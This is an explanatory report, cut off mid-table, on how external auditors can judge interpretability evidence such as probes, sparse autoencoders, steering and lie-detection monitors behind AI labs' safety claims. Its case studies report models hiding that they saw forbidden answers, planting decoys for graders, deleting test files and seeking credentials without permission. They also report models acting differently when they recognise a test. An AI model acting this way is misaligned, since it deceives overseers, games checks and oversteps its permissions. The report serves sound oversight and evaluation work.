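# The technical literacy external auditors need to judge interpretability evidence from AI labs

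## Interpretability evidence and the people who must judge it

Interpretability evidence about an AI model comes from its internal computation rather than from its outputs alone. AI labs, meaning companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable language models, increasingly use it to support safety claims. For example, a lab might argue that its model behaved well in a test, and that measurements inside the model showed no sign that it was behaving well only because it was being tested. People outside the lab then have to decide how far those measurements support the claim. Here, "auditor" means any of these people, whether they work for a regulator, a government institute or an independent evaluator.

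Auditors usually check safety claims. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI uses this term for a specific assertion about a model that bears on its safety and can be tested with evidence. A safety case combines such claims into one argument that the company manages a risk adequately. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more information would not be enough for outsiders to check these arguments, because many of the details are confidential and take expert judgement to interpret.

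### From text to activations

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an adjustment to every vector, partly from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds it to that vector. The vector for "bank" starts out the same in every sentence, but after a few layers it depends on whether "river" or "savings" came before it. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for each possible next token. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

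An activation is the vector that a model computes at a given layer for a given token. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) examined a model with 80 layers, in which a prompt of 100 tokens produces 8,000 activations. The numbers in these vectors are unlabelled, so researchers need tools to connect them to anything a person would recognise.

### Six tools and one question

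Suppose a lab gives a model a coding task in which it could delete someone's files, and the model leaves the files alone. An auditor would like to know whether the model recognized that it was being tested. This recognition, whether or not the model states it, is called evaluation awareness.

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict a property. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built one from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The researchers recorded the activation *a* at the last token of each prompt and averaged the differences:

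$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a_i^{\text{real}} - a_i^{\text{test}}\right)$$

The result, *v*, is a direction in the space of activations. To score a new prompt, they measured how far its activation points along *v*. A low score means "looks like a test". They tried this on six models with public weights. In each, at the best layer, a randomly chosen benchmark question scored lower than a randomly chosen user message more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As a control, a comparison case where the effect should be absent, they replaced *v* with a random direction. They concluded from this that the separation was not a generic property of activations. However, this control cannot rule out that the probe responds to the style of benchmark questions. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* partly checked this by comparing its probes with simple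 rules that used only prompt length or special tokens.

A probe requires the researcher to choose a property in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few active items, called sparse features, from a large learned dictionary. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and gives it a short label. For example, a feature that is active on exam papers and on remarks about evaluations might be labeled "being tested" but actually respond to multiple-choice formatting. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, therefore treats SAE outputs as hypotheses that need further tests, however readable the labels are.

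Probes and features concern what information is present at a given layer. A circuit is a proposed set of internal parts and connections that together produce a behaviour, so it is a claim about mechanism. In the file-deletion case, a proposed circuit might include parts in early layers that respond to a suspiciously convenient set-up, a middle layer that combines their output into a signal for "this is a test", and later layers that use that signal to favour the cautious action. Any of these links could be wrong even if the others are right.

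Ablation tests such a proposal by removing or replacing an internal part and running the model again. If the model still spares the files after researchers remove the supposed test signal, that is some evidence that its caution did not depend on the signal. In the replacement variant, called patching, researchers copy activations from an intact prompt into a corrupted one and measure how much of the correct answer returns. Yoo used patching on a small model that answered questions about policy texts. For questions about whether a passage imposes an obligation, copying at the last token in two neighbouring layers restored part of the answer, enough to pass Yoo's threshold. With a differently worded prompt, no location in the model passed it.

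Steering adds or suppresses a direction in a model's activations to change its behaviour. Heidari and colleagues steered four of their models along the probe direction towards "test", and had another language model score the output from 0 to 3 for signs of evaluation awareness. The average score rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points, depending on the model. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes about being tested. Without steering, however, the probe's score hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test (the rank correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer). Strong steering also damaged the models, and one returned empty responses at some settings.

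A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns a model's activations into written explanations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents it as an advance on SAEs and other older tools, whose outputs trained researchers have to interpret. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a text about it. Another copy, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, because nobody knows the true explanation to compare the text against. When Anthropic applied an NLA to a coding test similar to the imagined one, the explanations contained signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned a test. Such signs appeared on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations with users.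 Anthropic warns that NLAs sometimes invent details, and it looks for recurring themes and independent confirmation before trusting the explanations.

All six tools require white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights, activations or gradients. Weights are the numbers fixed in training, and gradients measure how small changes inside the model would alter its output. Black-box access, which Brundage and colleagues describe as typical of third-party evaluations at the start of 2026, only lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers such things as code, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor with outside-the-box access but no white-box access can read a lab's report on a probe but cannot run the probe.

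### Why tests of behaviour became weaker evidence

Evaluators usually test a model for dangerous behaviour by putting it in a situation where it could misbehave and watching what it does. This assumes that the model would act the same way in real use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy paper from an organisation that tests models for deception, describes an experiment that casts doubt on this assumption. Apollo and OpenAI edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's model o3, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed remarks about being evaluated, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks. But Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar edits to reasoning models with public weights and found at most small changes in their answers.

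Labs could at first track how often a model recognised a test by counting how often its reasoning mentioned one, but that count has become hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, compared two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The newer model identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked after an interaction, against 12.5% for the older one. Yet it mentioned being evaluated unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), which cites these figures, points out that a falling count could mean either that a model recognises fewer tests or that it has merely stopped saying so.

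Written reasoning will probably become even less useful. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that better pretraining improves a model's ability to reason without writing anything down, and that later training can give it more control over what it does write. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Heidari and colleagues recount that an outside evaluator has already declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested.

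Labs have therefore examined the internals of their models. Anthropic's internal measurements of Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, found more unstated than stated evaluation awareness. Anthropic also suppressed internal directions linked to evaluation awareness in that model and in Opus 4.6. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic then saw some increase in certain forms of misaligned behaviour, which a test of behaviour alone would have missed.

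The tools may not be able to detect unstated awareness in a single conversation. They did poorly in the best direct test so far. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put the sign § in its answer whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. This gave them a known answer against which to check ten probes and two newer kinds of tool for reading activations, and none recovered it reliably. The sign is an imperfect measure, though. With a system prompt that brought out the trained habit, it appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, but on only 5% of prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The result therefore mostly concerns how well the tools detect that a model has recognized exam-like questions, which should be the easy case.

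### Who the auditors are

Regulators' staff decide whether a developer has met a legal duty. Under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must run state-of-the-art evaluations for several risks, including loss of control, and must minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. Officials applying that rule must judge whether a developer's tests still count as state of the art when the model can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research argues that the same weakness could undermine the aims of two US state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

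Government institutes have a more advisory role. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes how the institute independently tests leading systems before and after deployment, and how developers use the findings to strengthen their safeguards. The institute decides what to tell ministers and labs about a model's risks, but it is not a regulator, and the lab decides whether to release the model. Its researchers also study oversight itself. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards.

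Third-party evaluators are private organisations that assess models and publish their conclusions. METR, a nonprofit, judges how serious a company's risks are from the evidence it can get. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, then published a public one after the companies approved what it could disclose. Apollo Research addresses the narrower question of whether a model is inclined to deceive or sabotage. It assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on this question in July 2026 for the model's system card, the document a lab publishes about a new model.

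Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside a lab with some of the access its employees have. The arrangement is new. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun such work, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessments cover more than the finished model. Under the plan in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert their own controls, whether its evaluations can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs when staff use the models, and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks judging how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behaviour such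 as deception, though its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the terms are not comparable to an employee's.

### What technical literacy means here

For all of these people, technical literacy is the ability to tell what a measurement shows, what would make it misleading and what to ask for next. For example, Anthropic's figure of 16% for the destructive-coding test measures how often the NLA's explanations contained signs of evaluation awareness. It does not show that awareness made the model behave better, because counting explanations does not change anything inside the model. The figure would be misleading if the verbalizer tended to write about tests whenever the code was unusual. The rate of under 1% in real conversations is some reassurance, but many of those conversations presumably look nothing like a coding task with files at risk. A literate auditor would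 therefore ask for the rate in similar real coding sessions, and ask what the model did when researchers suppressed the signal.

None of this requires the auditor to train an NLA, but the auditor still needs the skill to judge evidence, even when it is readable. Yoo had a small language model write audit reports on 60 policy passages, using measurements from inside a second model as supporting evidence. In one condition, Yoo secretly swapped in measurements from a different passage. Human reviewers rated 39 of the 60 reports in that condition as largely correct about the policy but seriously misusing the internal evidence. Only three of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak. Because a language model wrote the reports, the results reveal little about how often people would make the same mistake. But a person can catch it without any research skill by asking whether the measurement comes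 from the case at hand and whether the conclusion would change without it.

Interpretability research requires other skills, such as choosing layers, training an SAE or designing an ablation. Some of an auditor's questions can't be answered without these skills, such as whether the text used to train an NLA made its explanations more likely to mention tests. The auditor has to rely on a specialist to answer them, and has to know enough to ask that specialist the right question.

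## From a measurement inside the model to a claim about safety

Suppose a lab runs the file-deletion test, finds no sign inside the model that it recognised a test, and concludes that the model is safe to release. That conclusion depends on a chain of premises, and the lab may not state them all:

1. The tool measures what its name says. A direction called "test awareness" might respond only to the style of exam questions.
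2. The model uses what the tool measures. A model can carry information about a test without acting on it.
3. The finding holds outside the test data. It should be true of real coding sessions, and of the version of the model that the lab releases.
4. The search would have found the problem if there had been one.
5. The risk is therefore low. This step also depends on how much harm the model could do and on what would stop it.

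Some claims need only part of the chain. A lab might claim that something is present in a model, that it is absent, that it explains a behaviour, or that the lab can monitor it. The table shows what each claim needs before anyone draws a conclusion about risk.

| Claim | Tool measures what its name says | Model uses it | Holds outside the test data | Search would have found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
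| Present: "the model recognised this test" | Yes | No | Only if the claim goes beyond the cases examined | No |
| Explains: "it spared the files because it recognised the test" | Yes | Yes | Only if the claim goes beyond the cases examined | No |
| Can be monitored: "we will notice when it recognises a test" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, at a known rate |
| Absent: "it has no hidden harmful goal" | Yes | Yes, in a modified form | Yes | Yes |

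A monitor can work even if the model does not use the signal it detects, just as a smoke alarm works even though smoke does not cause fires. But if the signal is only correlated with the behaviour, further training could break that correlation, so the lab would have to check the monitor again.

Claims that a problem is absent need the most support. They cover every form the problem could take, including those for which the lab has no probe or feature. They also need a modified version of the premise about use, namely that a harmful plan would have to pass through the part of the model that the tool reads. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked about Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, if the model were deceptive, wouldn't Anthropic have observed the same things? The writer strongly doubted that the model was deceptive, but very little of that doubt came from the evidence in the card.

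Some arithmetic shows why this question matters. Let *s* be the probability that a search finds a problem if there is one, and assume that the search never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing then changes the odds of a problem as follows:

$$\text{odds after the search} = (1-s)\times\text{odds before the search}$$

If an auditor starts with a 5% probability that a model has a hidden harmful goal, a clean result from a search that would detect such a goal 90% of the time (*s* = 0.9) lowers that probability to about 0.5%. With *s* = 0.2, it falls only to about 4%. The auditor can't tell these cases apart if the report gives the clean result without an estimate of *s*. Using several tools helps only if they miss different problems. Two tools that each miss 30% of problems together miss 9% if their failures are independent, but still 30% if they miss the same ones.

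### What Anthropic found inside Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has more than 30 pages on the model's internals. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable model when the card appeared in April, and the company released it only to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The researchers used steering, an activation verbalizer like the one in an NLA, and an SAE trained on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

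Much of this material consists of claims of presence about single transcripts. In one, the model was told not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. Its search was too broad, and it saw the answer. It then submitted that answer without disclosing the source, and widened its confidence interval so the result would not look suspicious. Features labelled as avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active as it did so. These activations add only a little evidence, because the model had already written in its reasoning that the interval should look tight but not implausibly tight.

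Interpreting another transcript depends more on the internal evidence. The task prohibited macros (small automated scripts), but the model used them anyway and defined an unused variable stating that it had not. The model never mentioned grading, but the verbalizer's explanations described the variable as a trick and as a marker meant for possible checkers. If the verbalizer is accurate, it revealed a motive that the output did not state, although an auditor could have guessed it from the variable alone. Anthropic notes that it did not test whether this hidden reasoning about a grader affected what the model did, so it can claim that the reasoning was present but not yet that it explains the behavior.

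The same pages show how easily inactive features can be taken as evidence that a model had no bad intent. No concerning features were active when the model wrote the overly broad database search, and Anthropic took this to suggest that the search was an accident. In a different transcript, the model deleted a test file after being told not to modify test files. The verbalizer's explanations mentioned a grader on about 10% of tokens, but the researchers found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader. Here Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected that the SAE was too limited to have learned the feature. Both readings may be right. But if the SAE can lack a feature for graders, it can also lack one for deliberate snooping, so an auditor should ask whether such features become active when a model snoops on purpose.

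Anthropic also tested its SAE as a monitor during training. It chose features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. It periodically sampled training transcripts and flagged those in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and Anthropic discarded groups in which the model was merely reading about a concept or writing fiction. People then reviewed the most worrying groups. The method found real problems. In one case, the model lacked the right tool for a task in a web browser, so it opened the computer's application finder and used it to run commands. This supports the claim that the monitor can find problems, but it doesn't show how many the monitor misses, because the threshold determines how many transcripts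 Anthropic flags, regardless of how many are bad.

The best-supported explanation concerns destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Anthropic cut off real transcripts just before such an action and had an earlier version of the model continue them many times. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or traits like "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the opposite effect. In transcripts without steering, the researchers also found more activity along the positive emotion directions before destructive actions than before comparable harmless ones. The two results support each other because the directions can change the behaviour when steered and also vary with it naturally. But the researchers tried a large panel of candidate directions, so an auditor would want to know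 how many had no reliable effect.

A feature's label may also give the wrong idea of what the feature does. Anthropic examined a transcript in which the model searched for login credentials it had no permission to use while a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Strengthening the feature made the model stop and refuse, although the label suggests it would make the search more likely. Weakening it also reduced the searching, but the model then did the task by ordinary means. Anthropic interprets the feature as representing both the risky idea and disapproval of it. An auditor who knew only the label and the activation could not have predicted either result.

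The figures for evaluation awareness depend on whether one counts turns or conversations. Anthropic took simulated audit conversations, removed those that openly mentioned testing, and applied the verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns. Of these turns, 83.0% showed no awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed awareness, mostly without the model stating it. Only 71.3% of the conversations, however, were free of unstated awareness. The count by conversation matters more for judging the tests, because a model that recognises a test in one turn might behave differently in all the turns that follow.

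As a control, Anthropic applied the verbalizer to about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions inside the company and found unstated evaluation awareness in only seven. The verbalizer therefore probably doesn't write about tests regardless of its input, though Anthropic adds that it might do so more often in real situations with higher stakes. Anthropic also built a probe for evaluation awareness, but its scores correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's results, so at least one of the tools must measure evaluation awareness poorly. Anthropic presents four examples that both tools flagged. This agreement makes those four more credible but doesn't show which tool more accurately estimates how often evaluation awareness occurs.

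All of these analyses used early versions of the model, and Anthropic says the behaviours may not fully represent those of the final version. Anthropic also found that a given feature's effect on behaviour often changed in the later stages of training, so a steering result from an early version may not hold for the final one.

### How much the safety case depends on these results

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated the same day as the system card, rates the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models. Anthropic separately estimates how likely the model is to attempt a harmful action and how likely an attempt is to succeed. For the first estimate, it lists its alignment audit, trial use inside the company, checks on training, experience with earlier models, and tests of the model's ability to act covertly. Interpretability appears in the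 discussion of earlier models rather than as a separate item. Anthropic writes there that it is "further reassured" by the "limited amount" of such work it has done on recent models. It is therefore using the interpretability results in that passage as additional support for a claim of absence it already accepts on other grounds.

The most important premise is that the search would have found a problem. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, summarises Anthropic as arguing that the assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment in Mythos Preview, meaning roughly that the model consistently pursued harmful goals. Anthropic supports this partly with tests of what the model can hide. In one, researchers gave models a password and told them never to reveal it, even in their reasoning, while another AI tried to extract it. No model kept the secret very reliably over long conversations.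 Anthropic therefore has moderate confidence that a misaligned Mythos Preview could not have evaded the assessment, but warns that keeping a secret stated in the prompt may be unrealistically hard. This evidence is about behaviour, and the white-box section gives no rate at which the SAE or the verbalizer detects deliberately planted problems.

The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that by August, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into eight claims. Claim 3 is that unknown severe pervasive misalignment, as opposed to misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, concerning experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the training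 of the models in question, and the alignment assessment. Each concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the step to "very unlikely" depends on how independent the four claims are of each other.

Interpretability evidence bears most directly on Claim 3.4, which states that such misalignment is unlikely "given our alignment assessment". The claim refers to the assessment as a whole and doesn't specify how much it depends on interpretability. An auditor can find out by asking whether Anthropic would still make the claim without the interpretability results. If so, the results are background, and an auditor with little time should examine other evidence. If not, Anthropic needs to show how often its tools find a known problem. Anthropic lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes and that models may be better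 at acting covertly than it believes. Either would weaken the premise that the assessment would have found such misalignment if it existed.

### How METR reviewed two of these cases

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar argument about Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) scores each claim on whether Anthropic provided adequate information, whether its analysis was rigorous, and whether METR agreed. METR read an unredacted version of the report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR also drew on its own tests of what the model can do.

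Claim 2 was that the alignment assessment, "drawing on simulated scenarios, interpretability investigations", monitoring and external testing, had found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals. METR agreed, and rated both the information and the rigour as sufficient. Claim 3 was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment. METR found significant issues with the rigour for this claim and gave its own view as "uncertain".

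These verdicts are consistent, because Claim 2 is only about what a search found. A reader can accept that Anthropic looked and found nothing while doubting that it would have found a problem if there were one. Claim 3 is that it would have, and METR did not think the evidence for this was strong enough. The model had shown some misaligned behaviour that the assessment missed, so there might be more. METR also expected that models could recognise the test scenarios as artificial. Anthropic's report also listed "exploratory interpretability" work among the support for Claim 3, so some of the interpretability evidence was for the claim that METR would not endorse.

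METR raised four points about Claim 2. Three concern the model's trained character, its refusals to help with safety research, and a test of covert sabotage. The fourth is that Anthropic never said what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would count as evidence of dangerous goals. None of the four concerns a probe, a feature or a steering result, but the fourth applies just as well to interpretability. If a lab doesn't say in advance which internal finding would change its mind, it can explain away almost any finding afterwards.

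The covert sabotage test also shows how an auditor can learn from an error. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably less capable of covert sabotage than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the report's other experiments. An auditor who can't rerun a probe can still use a lab's known errors to judge how far to trust its other results.

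METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR could therefore reach this verdict without settling whether the model could hide its goals.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar position on the August report but were more open about their doubts. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

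Jurkovic and colleagues call this second review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the access that Anthropic announced that month for its embedded METR team. They could therefore check whether the argument follows from the evidence that Anthropic wrote down, but not whether that evidence is correct. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, though it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions.

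### Why a finding needs a null hypothesis

An auditor who does get to examine a measurement can begin by asking what the same method would find if there were nothing to find. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the data with standard methods. Some parts of its brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested so many locations that some passed by chance, and they had not corrected for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, and worse versions of it. Probes, SAEs and methods for finding circuits have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

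The paper demonstrates this with BERT, an older language model, after randomising all its weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, then looked for and found activity that correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe trained on the activations also did better than guessing. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, as with the salmon. The probe is a harder case because even a random network passes on some information about the words in its input, and a probe can learn to use it on its own.

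A null hypothesis describes the situation in which the claimed effect does not exist. For a probe, the simplest version is that the same method would do equally well on a network with the same design and random weights. Suppose a probe for test awareness is right 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but the same procedure scores 75% on a random network. Most of the improvement over guessing would then come from the text and the probe rather than from anything the model had learned.

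To turn this into a formal test, researchers repeat the procedure on *B* randomised networks and count how many of them, *k*, score at least as well as the real model:

$$p=\frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

A small *p* means that a score that high would be rare under the null hypothesis. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. A lab can therefore run a basic version of the test with little compute, even on a large model. Some other nulls, such as shuffling the labels, require no retraining.

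The null has to match the rival explanation, though. Comparison with a random network shows whether the model's training matters, but not whether a probe responds to test awareness or to the style of exam questions, since a trained model represents both. To distinguish between those, the auditor needs results on ordinary material written in exam style. Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview includes some well-chosen comparisons. For example, when Anthropic steered the model away from evaluation awareness, it also steered along directions built from neutral pairs of sentences about a train arriving at or leaving a station. But Anthropic also found "manipulation" features active in transcripts where the model covered up what it had done, and it does not report how often the same features are active in innocent transcripts.

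*The Dead Salmons* also describes a problem that no null hypothesis can solve. It treats an explanation *e* as a simplified model that predicts the answers to questions about the real one, such as what would happen if someone removed a certain part. The error of the explanation is the average difference *D* between its answers and the true ones, over the questions *q* that matter:

$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[D(\text{true answer to }q,\ \text{answer of }e\text{ to }q)\right]$$

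Sometimes two incompatible explanations tie for the lowest error. Suppose a model has two separate pathways, each sufficient to make it spare the files. One team might find the first pathway and another team the second, and each could show that its pathway produces the behaviour. More data of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement. The researchers would need a different kind of experiment, such as removing both pathways at once. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits equally well rather than picking one.

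*The Dead Salmons* argues that an interpretability claim needs evidence that singles out the right explanation, even if a network does carry out one particular computation that better methods will eventually find. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them. That seems fair for research, but a lab that cites an exploratory finding to support a safety claim is treating it as evidence, so the auditor can reasonably ask for a test against the null hypothesis.

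Testing against a null hypothesis helps avoid finding something that isn't there. A claim that a problem is absent carries the risk of having missed it, so the tools also need to be tested on a model that the auditor knows has the problem. Donnelly and colleagues trained such a model to mark suspected tests with a sign, and the tools did badly on it. A lab that reports finding no problem should be able to say how the same tools performed on a model with a planted problem, and how closely that problem resembled the one it claims to rule out.

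### Whether interpretability should decide a release

With all these premises still open, there is a strong case against making interpretability the deciding test for deployment. Access to a model's internals does not guarantee an understanding of them. Regulators care about what a model does in use, which they can study more directly by testing it on realistic tasks and monitoring it after release, and they can restrict it if something goes wrong. If they demanded an explanation of the mechanism instead, they might hold back a well-tested model because nobody could find a neat circuit, or approve a poorly tested one on the strength of a persuasive diagram. METR's two verdicts fit this view. The March verdict relied on weeks of public use without a major incident, and the October verdict relied on the models' limited capabilities.

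The best reply is that those grounds may not last. Capabilities are growing, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. The UK AI Security Institute found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. It said this was not enough to conclude that they never would, because every model it tested could tell its scenarios from real use when asked. Examining a model's internals is one of the few ways to investigate whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test, even if present tools cannot settle the question.

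The four kinds of claim suggest a limited role for interpretability, and the reply doesn't require it to decide everything. A claim that something is present needs few premises, so a finding that survives a suitable null could justify delaying a release while the lab investigates. A clean result should not be enough to approve a release, because a claim of absence needs nearly all the premises. But if internal findings can only count against a lab, the lab has a reason to search less thoroughly. A regulator could reduce that incentive by agreeing on the search in advance, including the tools, the planted problems and the model version, and by requiring the lab to report the result whatever it is.

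## Checking evidence from probes

If a lab and a regulator agree in advance to search a model with a probe, they also need to know what each possible result would mean. An auditor mostly needs ordinary statistics to interpret these results. This section mainly uses the example of a probe for deception, though several of the experiments concern probes for evaluation awareness.

### How researchers train and score a probe

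A linear probe takes an activation *x* and turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot x+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant *b*. The sigmoid function σ then converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, a total of 2 becomes about 0.88, and a total of −2 becomes about 0.12.

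To find *w* and *b*, researchers collect *N* activations with labels, such as *y* = 1 for a deceptive reply and *y* = 0 for an honest one. They then adjust the weights step by step to reduce the average error:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

A confident score for the wrong class adds the most to this sum. (Heidari and colleagues skipped this step for their test-awareness probe and used a difference between averages as *w*.) The score, which looks like a probability, reflects the mix of examples in the training data. If half of those examples were lies, a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of a lie in ordinary use, where lies are presumably much rarer.

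The labels usually come from how researchers got the model to lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) rebuilds a probe that Apollo Research published the year before. The probe's training data combines short factual statements with system prompts that tell the model to be honest or deceptive. Each label therefore records which instruction the model received, and the probe might respond to the instruction more than to the lie.

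A probe's success on its training data means very little. An activation with 5,000 numbers gives the probe 5,000 weights, which is enough to fit almost any labels on up to about 5,000 examples, even random labels. Researchers therefore test the probe on held-out examples, which were not used in training. Closely related examples have to go in the same set, either training or test. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie detectors on transcripts about some 450 factual statements per model, with 6 to 12 transcripts for each statement. They kept all the transcripts about a statement in the same set, so a detector could not score well by remembering which statements went with lies.

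The usual summary of a held-out test is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Anyone who uses the probe has to pick a threshold score above which it flags a reply. The AUROC does not depend on this choice, but the true positive rate and the false positive rate do. The true positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of lies that the probe flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest replies that it flags. Researchers often fix the false positive rate at a level that human reviewers could cope with, such as 1%, and report the sensitivity at that level.

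The same probe can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe for false claims in AI agents' reports on everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but at a false positive rate of 1% it caught only 7 of the 37 runs that contained false claims. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. The AUROC averages over all the honest runs, while a strict threshold depends on the few honest runs with the highest scores, and those can score higher than most of the runs with false claims.

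Zhang and colleagues counted detections per run, but their 1% false positive rate is per turn. Runs in their benchmark lasted 16 turns on average. If errors in different turns were independent, the probe would flag about 15% of honest runs of that length. The activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts that Google's Gemini models had produced. The result shows that one model's activations can help to detect another's false claims, but it is not evidence about what happened inside Gemini.

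Small errors in setting the threshold can greatly change a probe's reported detection rate. Apollo Research reported that its probe caught 96% of lies in one test at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores, although the method called for one average score per reply. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2%. An auditor who had seen only the published description could not have found the problem.

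### What a flag means when deception is rare

In this invented example, a lab runs a probe on 100,000 transcripts. The probe has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, which is better than many of the real probes in this section. The table shows the results if 1% or 0.1% of the transcripts are deceptive.

| | 1% deceptive | 0.1% deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive transcripts | 1,000 | 100 |
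| Correct flags (90% of these) | 900 | 90 |
| Honest transcripts | 99,000 | 99,900 |
| False flags (2% of these) | 1,980 | 1,998 |
| All flags | 2,880 | 2,088 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 31% | 4% |

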